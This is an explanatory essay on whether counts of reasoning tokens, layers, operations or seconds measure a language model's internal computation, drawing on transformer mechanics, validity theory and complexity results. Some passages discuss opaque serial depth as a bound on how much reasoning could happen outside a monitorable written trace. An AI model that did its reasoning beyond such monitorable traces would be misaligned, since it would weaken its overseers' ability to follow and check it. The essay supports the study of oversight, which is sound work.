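# Do counts of reasoning steps or layers measure a neural model's internal computation?

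## What can be counted, and what the count is supposed to show

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through very many simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Its rules come from training rather than a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that work with text. The parameters come with no explanation of what they do, so anyone who wants to know how much computation went into an answer usually counts things that are easier to observe, namely the words of reasoning the model wrote first, the layers in the network, the times it repeats them, the arithmetic operations, or the seconds taken.

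Most of these numbers are easy to get but hard to interpret. A thousand words of reasoning may contain a long calculation, or a short one with a lot of padding. The way these models produce text partly determines which of the two a reader should suspect.

### How a transformer produces text

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the token's running internal state, called the residual stream, as the sum of this original list and the outputs of all the layers so far.

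A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, combines information from their residual streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the token's own stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The second part, a feed-forward network, then processes each token's stream separately and adds its result to that stream. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 such layers. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token. One full run from input to output is called a forward pass.

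Each layer only adds to a running sum, so a layer can add next to nothing and still be counted. Elhage and colleagues point out that the original token has a direct path to the output, past all the layers, and that this path seems to help with simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The network still runs all its layers for that prediction. The researchers also saw hints that some components mainly remove what earlier ones had put in, which a layer count doesn't show either.

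A computer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once within a layer, but it has to run the layers in order. It also has to generate the output tokens in order. A transformer ordinarily produces one word at a time and adds it to the input before generating the next, as Quanta Magazine explains in *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

That loop is why written reasoning helps. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A later pass can draw on the states of earlier tokens through attention, but each layer can read only the states at its own level. Suppose the network has worked out an intermediate result by layer 90. Layer 5 of the next pass can't use that result unless the model writes it down as a token. The token then enters at the bottom of the network, so all 96 layers can build on it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026)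 state in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, in transformers generally, written tokens are the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

To add two 20-digit numbers by hand, one starts at the ones column and works leftward, because each column needs the carry from the column before. A model that writes out the columns can read each carry from its own text. In 2022 a team at Google showed that asking language models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them. A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes before its answer and then takes back as input. Developers now routinely train reasoning models to write long traces.

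A trace of 500 tokens means about 500 extra forward passes. In a 96-layer model, that allows a chain of 500 × 96 = 48,000 sequential layers, provided that each token builds on the one before. We can use the token count to work out how much sequential computation is possible, but not what the model actually computes.

### Four things a count might stand for

"How much the model computed" has at least four meanings, and a sum of eight numbers is enough to separate them.

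One way to sum eight numbers is to add the second to the first, the third to that result, and so on. This takes seven additions, and each after the first needs the result of the one before. Another way is to add the numbers in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the final two. This also takes seven additions, but those in the same round can be done at the same time, so the sum takes only three rounds. *Total work* is the number of operations carried out, which is seven for both methods. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, which is seven for the first method and three for the second.

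*Used computation* is the part of the computation that the answer causally depends on. If a program also multiplies the eight numbers and discards the product, its total work doubles but its used computation does not change.

| How the program gets the sum | Operations carried out | Longest chain | Operations the sum depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one number after another | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Adds in pairs, as a tree | 7 | 3 | 7 |
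| Adds as a tree, and also computes a product it discards | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Looks the answer up in a stored table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Problem demand* is how much computation a problem requires, regardless of how much a given program uses. For example, summing eight numbers takes at least seven additions, because each addition turns two numbers into one. Even if additions can run in parallel, two rounds can combine at most four numbers, so eight numbers need at least three rounds. These minimums are the same for every method that finds the sum by adding two numbers at a time.

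The lookup in the last row doesn't count as beating them, because its table would need 10<sup>16</sup> entries for eight two-digit numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same problem in defining the depth of a neural network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A giant lookup table would make the depth of almost anything look small, so they admit only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. This limit doesn't rule out recall on a single question. A model may have seen this exact sum in its training data and recall the answer, in which case what the problem requires is a poor guide to what the model did in that run.

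Whether a step counts as used computation can depend on how an experimenter tests it. Suppose a program adds zero while computing a sum. Deleting that step leaves the sum correct, but corrupting the step's result makes the sum wrong. Studies of language models use both kinds of test.

In a language model, one of the four quantities can also easily change while another stays the same. A prompt a hundred times longer takes roughly a hundred times as much work, or somewhat more, but the number of layers in sequence does not change.

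### When a count is a valid measure

Psychologists faced this kind of problem early because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call such an unobserved attribute a construct and ask what justifies treating a test score as a measure of it. One of their examples is hunger. Hours since the last feeding is an exact number, but a theorist who defines hunger as a need of the body's tissues can't equate the two, because animals that ate at the same time may have used very different amounts of energy since.

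A valid measure has to vary with its target. The usual evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing, and Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that those measures should use methods as different as possible. If trace length measures how demanding a problem is, it should rise and fall with an independent estimate of that demand, such as the number of steps a known algorithm needs to solve the problem.

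A measure of computation must also not vary with other things, and many plausible measures fail this test. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals, in which one apparatus was an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst scores on the wheel correlated at 0.87, while repeat measurements of the same drive correlated at 0.83 and 0.92. Scores for different drives therefore agreed about as closely as repeated scores for the same drive, and they owed much to the wheel itself. Token counts could easily have the same problem, because some models are wordy and will produce high counts for hard problems, easy problems and small talk.

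Finally, the measure has to change when an experiment changes the target, and stay the same when an experiment changes only the measure's surroundings. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching. If coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the scores, the test measures intellectual functioning poorly. The equivalent here is to instruct a model to write at greater length and check whether anything else changes.

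Validity theorists disagree about what validity requires. For Cronbach and Meehl, validity comes in degrees, and the evidence for it is a network of relations between the construct and observable things. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, find this too loose. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the result, and correlations are at best a sign of that. This stricter standard often cannot be met with human subjects, but it is much easier to meet with neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same question, delete a layer, overwrite an internal state or cut a trace short. A correlation that has not been followed up with such an experiment is weaker evidence about a network than it would be about a person.

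Theory can also give people reason to trust a measure. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and that it later replaced touch as the standard because it gave regular results and physics came to explain why mercury expands. Of the counts used on language models, serial depth comes closest to having such a theory, in the mathematics of circuits, while trace length has much less theoretical support.

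The field does not have a strong record on this sort of checking. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests of what language models can do, in *Measuring what Matters*. They found that 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend, among other things, measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", as Campbell and Fiske also demanded.

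### A ceiling, a correlate, or a measurement

How valid a count must be depends on the claim it is used to support. The least demanding claim is an upper limit on what the model did, and depth counts are mostly of this type. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is likely to be intractable, so they take one circuit that computes the network's function and report its depth. The true depth can be lower, and any given answer may use only a fraction of it, so the reported depth can't support a claim about how deeply the model reasoned. It can support the claim that the model must have written something down to solve a problem, if the problem is known to require more than that depth.

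People already rely on upper limits of this kind. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the company's Astra model by saying that its depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that overseers could therefore still follow its reasoning in the written trace. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to track and report a depth figure for their models, to complement direct tests of whether the trace can be monitored.

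*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much a depth count can depend on one assumption. The paper assesses a model that drafts text and revises it over a series of steps. Depth here means the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable intermediate result. The upper bound for DiffusionGemma is 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary model if the text between steps counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't. Both calculations are sound, but choosing between them requires a separate judgement about whether that text is readable.

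If a count is a correlate of its target, the two tend to rise together across many problems or many models. This is a stronger claim about the world but a weaker one about any single case. For example, under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A company may contest the resulting classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Allowing this is sensible because correlates have exceptions. However, the threshold counts operations in training, which don't indicate how much a finished model computes for one answer.

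Even a respectable correlation between two measures can leave most of their variance unshared. By the arithmetic that Cronbach and Meehl use, a correlation of 0.60 means that the measures share 36% of their variance.

The most ambitious claim is that a count measures how much computation a model used to produce one particular answer. Evidence from many cases does not automatically support this claim. In psychology, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of how people differ from one another does not describe what goes on inside one person, and that conclusions about an individual need a model of that individual's own processes. Suppose a reasoning model writes 300 tokens on average for easy problems and 3,000 for hard ones, then answers the same question twice, once with 1,200 tokens and once with 2,000. The longer run certainly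 involved more total computation, because each extra token required a forward pass, but it may not have involved more computation that the answer depended on. The extra 800 tokens may contain a step the answer needed, or a third check of a result that was already right. To find out which, someone would have to remove or alter those tokens and see whether the answer changes.

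## Arithmetic operations, running time and billed tokens

Of the counts in common use, the number of arithmetic operations is the closest to total work, and anyone can estimate it from the size of the model and the length of the text. Running time and billed tokens are easier to obtain. All three agree fairly well when one model runs on one machine, but otherwise they can differ by large factors, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

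### Two operations per parameter

Most of a transformer's parameters are in large tables called matrices. To compute one number in a matrix's output, the program multiplies each number in the input list by one parameter and adds the products. For a list of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions. Each parameter therefore accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), leaving out small items such as normalisation.

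Attention adds a cost that involves no parameters. In every layer, weighting an earlier token and adding in its information each take about two operations per entry in the token's list, so Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds a second term:

operations per token ≈ 2*N* + 4 × layers × width × context length

Width is the length of the token's list inside attention, and context length is the number of tokens so far. Kaplan and colleagues use 2 instead of 4. The 2 is right for the average token, which has only half the text before it, and the 4 is right for a new token at the end.

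A model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 8 billion parameters, so the first term is 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. At 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 4% to that. The two terms are equal at about 25,000 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens attention takes four times as many operations as everything else. A token late in a very long trace can therefore take several times as many operations as an early one.

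The formula doesn't depend on the content of the text. An ordinary model does as much arithmetic to complete a stock phrase as to produce the crucial digit in a long multiplication, if the two tokens come equally far into the text. It does more arithmetic on a hard problem only if it writes more tokens about it.

Mixture-of-experts models split the feed-forward part of a layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The rule of about two operations per parameter then applies only to the active parameters, the ones a token passes through. Google's Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active (Davidson, 2026, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*). Processing one token therefore takes about 7.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations rather than 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The router usually picks the same number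 of experts for every token, so the number of operations still doesn't vary with difficulty. It does vary in models with early exit, which can skip the remaining layers once an intermediate prediction seems good enough.

Within one ordinary model, counting tokens is nearly as good as counting operations. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) measures the overhead of repeatedly interrupting a trace to ask for a provisional answer. The interruptions increased the number of tokens by 45% to 85% and the number of operations by 43% to 83%.

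### The same arithmetic in longer and shorter chains

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters writes 100 tokens. Leaving aside attention and the prompt, the first needs 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1,000 operations and the second needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 100, so both need 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>. But the small model makes 1,000 passes in sequence, while the large one makes 100. If the small model has 40 layers and the large one has 80, the longest possible chains are 40,000 layers for the small model and 8,000 for the large one.

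Work can also grow while the chain stays the same. Developers often have a model answer a question many times independently and take the most common answer. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, analyse this with the standard tools for parallel algorithms. In their formulas for generating *K* answers to a prompt, the work is multiplied by *K*, but the depth does not depend on *K*.

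| What the model writes | Operations, without attention | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,000 |
| 100 billion parameters, 100 tokens | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 100 |
| 10 billion parameters, 48 parallel answers of 1,000 tokens | 9.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,000 |
| 10 billion parameters, 48 such answers, each building on the last | 9.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 48,000 |

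The last two rows both total 48,000 tokens, so the serial depth can't be determined from a bill that gives only the total. The longer chain also isn't necessarily the better use of the tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and all three did better with a majority vote over independent answers than with attempts that built on earlier ones.

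### Why seconds are a poor index

To generate a token, a chip has to read every active parameter from its memory and calculate with it. In Erdil's simplest model, the slower of these two steps sets the time per token. Nvidia's H100 chip reads its full 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, so it reads 10 billion two-byte parameters in about 6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.02 milliseconds, at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. With a single user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time reading memory.

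This has two consequences for anyone timing a model. First, if an engineer stores each parameter in half a byte, the reading time falls to a quarter while the number of operations stays the same. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes the same bottleneck on ordinary desktop and server processors, where moving fewer bytes reduces the time almost in proportion. Second, a provider can batch requests, because the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to many users' tokens. On the figures above, about 300 requests could share a pass before arithmetic took longer than reading the parameters. A user's waiting time therefore depends partly on how the provider groups that user's request with others.

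Large models run on many chips, which must exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil finds that this makes the number of layers matter more for speed than their width. He cites best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest did about 67 times the arithmetic of the smallest in 8 times the time, so time per token grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. By that rule, the 100-billion-parameter model above would finish its 100 tokens in about a third of the time the smaller model needs for 1,000, although both do the same amount of arithmetic.

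Prompts are another case where running time doesn't track the amount of arithmetic. A model reads its prompt in parallel, so reading 10,000 tokens takes much less time than generating 10,000, though the arithmetic is about the same. Providers can also store the results of reading a prompt and reuse them when the same text is sent again, so the second request skips some of the computation. OpenAI lists separate prices for such cached input.

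Speculative decoding, which many providers use to save time, also makes the number of tokens differ from the number of passes. A small draft model writes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If it accepts four drafted tokens, one pass of the large model yields five tokens. The technique doesn't change how likely the large model is to produce any given text, under assumptions that *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes to the original papers. The total arithmetic usually increases, because the draft model does its own computation and the large model also processes the tokens it rejects.

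The time saved varies a great deal. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost fivefold over ordinary generation with Llama 3.1 70B, using a refined version of the technique. But speedups often shrink as a server gets busier, for reasons Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and found that the number of drafted tokens the large model accepted in a row differed markedly between requests, datasets and positions in the text. Two traces of equal length from the same model can therefore take different times because the text of one was more predictable to the draft model, which is a different and much smaller model.

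A model can start its answer sooner than another model and still perform more arithmetic operations. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) compares a model trained to write out its reasoning with a looped model, which instead sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. It reports that the looped model began its answer after 0.09 seconds, compared with 3.17 seconds for the model that wrote out its reasoning. The looped model also needed the fewest forward passes of the methods tested, but its estimated number of operations was higher than that of the other reasoning methods.

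Running time is more informative when the model, the machine and the software stay fixed. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) tested two language models that sort search results, and running time rose with the number of operations in both. Users of a commercial service can't hold those conditions fixed, and they usually don't know when the provider changes them.

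### Cost measures that rank models differently

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same models can rank differently by parameter count, operations and speed. The Universal Transformer, which reuses its layers, looked much more efficient by parameter count than by operations, while the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, looked much more efficient by operations than by parameter count.

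One of their examples changes little except the patch size in ViT-Base, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model had 86.5 million parameters, used 78.5 billion operations per image and took 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters, used 0.93 billion operations and took 0.11 milliseconds. The version with more parameters did about one eighty-fourth of the arithmetic because it had far fewer tokens to process.

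Another example compares a 48-layer version of the model with a much wider version that had similar numbers of parameters and operations. The deep version was clearly more efficient by those two measures, but the wide version was not necessarily worse in time per image, because more of its operations could run at once. Dehghani and colleagues considered parameter count the most misleading of the three measures and recommended reporting all of them. They also noted that most measures correlate within one family of models. Operation counts also depend on convention, because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

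*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that refine many tokens at once. It expresses their speed in tokens per second as operations per second divided by operations per token. Operations per second depend mainly on how well the workload suits the hardware, while operations per token depend mainly on the model. A model may therefore produce more tokens per second only because its workload suits the hardware better.

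Changing the measure can alter the size of a result without overturning it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) studies how the amount of training a model needs grows with the number of reasoning steps in a problem. The growth followed a power law whether the researchers counted tokens, operations or hours of chip time. However, for problems with logical quantifiers, the exponent was 2.60 when they counted training steps and 3.12 when they counted operations. Doubling the reasoning depth would therefore multiply the number of training steps by about 6 and the number of operations by almost 9.

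### What a reported token count contains

There are good practical reasons to count tokens. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examination questions, measures efficiency in tokens because each one corresponds to a forward pass and a billed unit. Models divide text into tokens differently, but their counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9%, while differences in how they reasoned changed the counts roughly fivefold. The benchmark deliberately includes tokens spent on wordiness, which is reasonable for comparing bills but makes the count unsuitable as a measure of used computation. A token from a large model also takes more arithmetic than one from a small model.

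Users of commercial reasoning models usually cannot check the reasoning token count themselves. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that the company's interface does not show reasoning tokens, although they take up context and are billed as output. Anthropic returns a summary of its Claude models' reasoning or, by default on many of them, no reasoning text at all, and charges the same either way. Counting the words in a summary measures the summariser's output, and Anthropic's documentation on *extended thinking* warns that the billed count will not match the visible text.

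Reported token counts can also be coarse. Davidson found that the reasoning token counts for OpenAI's o3 model came in blocks of 64. The model averaged about 304 reasoning tokens in his experiment, so one block was about a fifth of a typical trace. To compare o3 with other models, he had to spread the values evenly within each block. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) includes an example request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, which is exactly 41 blocks of 64. This rounding hardly affects long traces, but it can hide differences between short ones.

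Because providers charge for text that users can't see, researchers have proposed ways to audit the token counts. *Predictive Auditing* uses the question and answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far off. *CoIn* (2025) has a third party check a cryptographic record of the hidden tokens and test whether samples of them are relevant to the answer. It reports catching inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. These studies show that overcharging is possible, but they don't show that any provider does it. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no audit can establish the true count as long as its evidence comes from the provider, and that auditors need evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a rerun by a third party.

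*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls on auditors to check that the hidden tokens contributed substantively to the answer, which is harder than checking how many there were. A provider could pass every check on quantity and still bill for a thousand repetitive tokens, as long as the model had generated them.

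## What a given number of steps makes possible in theory

Even an accurate token count does not show what those tokens allowed a model to compute. Computational complexity theory provides part of the answer. It sorts problems by the resources that any method of solving them needs, such as time, memory or parallel hardware. Theorists apply it to transformers by asking which problems a network of a given shape could solve if someone could choose its parameters freely instead of training it.

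### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple components, called gates, that work on ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

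Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size (at most about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> gates for some fixed *k*), using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. All but the NOT gates may take any number of inputs. Without majority gates, the class is AC<sup>0</sup>, which is provably smaller. Even with constant depth, TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can multiply two *n*-digit numbers or add up a list of *n* such numbers.

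A transformer that answers at once has much the same shape. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that everything it can compute lies within TC<sup>0</sup>, provided that it has "log precision", meaning that the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough bits to count positions in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof, which replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth, using majority gates for the averaging in attention, and then stacks the circuits for all the layers. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

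The limit depends on the assumed precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that it drops to AC<sup>0</sup> if the network uses a fixed number of bits however long the input gets. Such a network can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones. They also point out that earlier proofs assume the network adds many numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. They left open whether the TC<sup>0</sup> limit holds for log-precision floating-point numbers when rounding happens after each addition.

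Complexity theorists believe that many familiar problems lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Examples are deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two points, solving systems of linear equations, and simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

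### Composing a list of permutations

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after *n* instructions that each rearrange the row. Swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, and then moving the first cup to the end gives ACDEB. Starting again from ABCDE and following the same two instructions in the opposite order gives CBDEA. A circuit can add numbers in any order, but it can't solve this task just by counting how often each instruction occurs.

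In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log *n*, so a constant-depth method for the cups would give one for every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, as most theorists expect, no transformer of fixed depth can immediately give the correct answer for lists of every length.

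The problem is easy with written steps because the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction and needs only the latest one to continue. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in three ways. One group had to answer directly, another wrote out the intermediate arrangements, and a third received those arrangements as extra training labels but could not write them down and read them back. Only the models that wrote the steps did well. The others mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The third group's poor results make it less likely that the written steps helped only by providing more information during training.

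"Inherently serial" is a slightly misleading name for this problem, because the problem requires far less serial depth than the written solution uses. The written solution takes 1,000 sequential steps for a list of 1,000 instructions. One can instead combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, as in the tree method for summing eight numbers, and finish the same list in 10 rounds.

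### How power grows with written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how what a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table combines their results with the tighter limit that Li and colleagues proved for traces of logarithmic length.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What a log-precision transformer can solve |
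|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite automaton can do, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*<sup>2</sup> time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the second row can be explained by counting possible traces. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces of ten tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and output its answer. When the trace length grows with log *n*, the number of possible traces is polynomial in *n*, so the circuit stays within the permitted size. With 1,000 such tokens, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible traces, which is too many to check this way.

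For longer traces, Li and colleagues show that *T* written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention looks up the next gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward part computes the result. The number of tokens therefore equals the circuit's size, whatever its depth, so a long trace could represent a wide, shallow computation. Its length would then reflect total work much more than serial depth.

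These results prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find anything similar. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Li and colleagues store the circuit's wiring in the network's position codes and use a different network for each input length.

### How power grows with layers

Adding layers can extend what a transformer can compute much more than adding the same number of tokens. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study looped transformers whose layers repeat more often as the input gets longer. They prove that depth proportional to log *n* is enough to simulate finite automata and to find paths in graphs, although log *n* written steps don't take a transformer beyond TC<sup>0</sup>. A layer can carry out a whole round of the tree method because it updates the internal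 state at every position at once, whereas a written step passes on only one token.

Their results also apply to ordinary models with a fixed number of layers, if the input is short enough. A transformer with 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 5 layers can handle a list of *n* permutations, where the brackets mean rounding up. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 permutations and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) For graphs, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, but the construction also needs *n*<sup>3</sup> blank tokens, or about 2.1 million, so the layer count alone understates the computation required.

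Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled that distance, close to the 4 layers that the theory allows. Doubling the width added only about 7 permutations. For this kind of problem, we can therefore learn something about what a trained model can do in one pass from its number of layers, but not from its number of parameters alone.

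### When information is the bottleneck

Limits on information flow, like limits on circuit depth, can force a model to write out intermediate steps. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the amount of information that a transformer can bring together while producing one token. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the text at an arbitrary point. To produce the next token, the part after the cut may use only an *a*-bit summary of the part before it, computed without access to what comes later, and at most *b* tokens that attention selects from that earlier part. The computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. A problem is BAPO-hard if no constant values of *a* and *b* suffice for every input length.

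They prove lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens for three hard problems, assuming that *a* and *b* stay constant:

| Problem | Tokens needed, at least in proportion to | Tokens that suffice, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: do *n* bits contain more ones than zeros? | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Triplet matching: do two of *n* numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of a chosen number? | *n* | *n* |
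| Reachability: is there a path between two given points in a directed graph? | the number of edges | the square of the number of points |

The proof for majority shows the general idea. A summary of *a* bits can take only 2<sup>*a*</sup> values, so among more than 2<sup>*a*</sup> beginnings with different numbers of ones, two must have the same summary. Some continuation makes ones the majority after one of these beginnings but not after the other. Tomlinson and colleagues also place identical decoy tokens in both inputs so that attention selects the same tokens from each. The model then has the same information about both inputs, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. To cover written reasoning, they add enough decoys to keep the two inputs indistinguishable at every step of a short trace.

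Some hard problems can be solved with a trace shorter than the input. In pointer chasing, each entry of a list points to another entry, and the task is to follow these pointers *k* times. Following them takes about *k* tokens, however long the list is.

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 instances of each size. GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it was nearly always right, and its token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. Models could solve two BAPO-easy tasks, finding the largest number and checking whether two strings are equal, nearly perfectly without reasoning, and they did not write more as the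 inputs grew.

Linear growth alone would be weak evidence for the bound, because the obvious way to count ones also takes one step per bit. Tests that fixed the length of the reasoning give stronger evidence. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 reason in its visible output with exactly 50 or 100 words, it performed worse on triplets and reachability as the problems grew. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101. The researchers concluded that the model's hidden reasoning was often much longer than necessary.

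The circuit results and the BAPO results disagree about which problems need written steps at all:

| Problem | Needs steps by the circuit limit? | Needs steps by the BAPO limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | No | No |
| Majority | No, a single majority gate solves it | Yes |
| Composing permutations of five items | Yes, if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup> | No |
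| Reachability in a directed graph | Yes, on a similar assumption | Yes |

The permutation entry in the last column follows from the definition. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a seven-bit summary can record the combined effect of everything before the cut. Yet small transformers fail at this task without written steps, and GPT-5.2 fails at majority without them, so neither theory alone predicts where models need to write. The result for parity changes under a third idealisation, hard attention, in which each attention head looks only at the highest-scoring token. Parity then needs a number of steps proportional to *n*, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The number of steps a problem requires therefore depends on the machine assumed.

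### From possible steps to used steps

These theorems bound what a transformer can do with a given number of steps, but they don't imply that a model that wrote *n* steps needed or used all of them.

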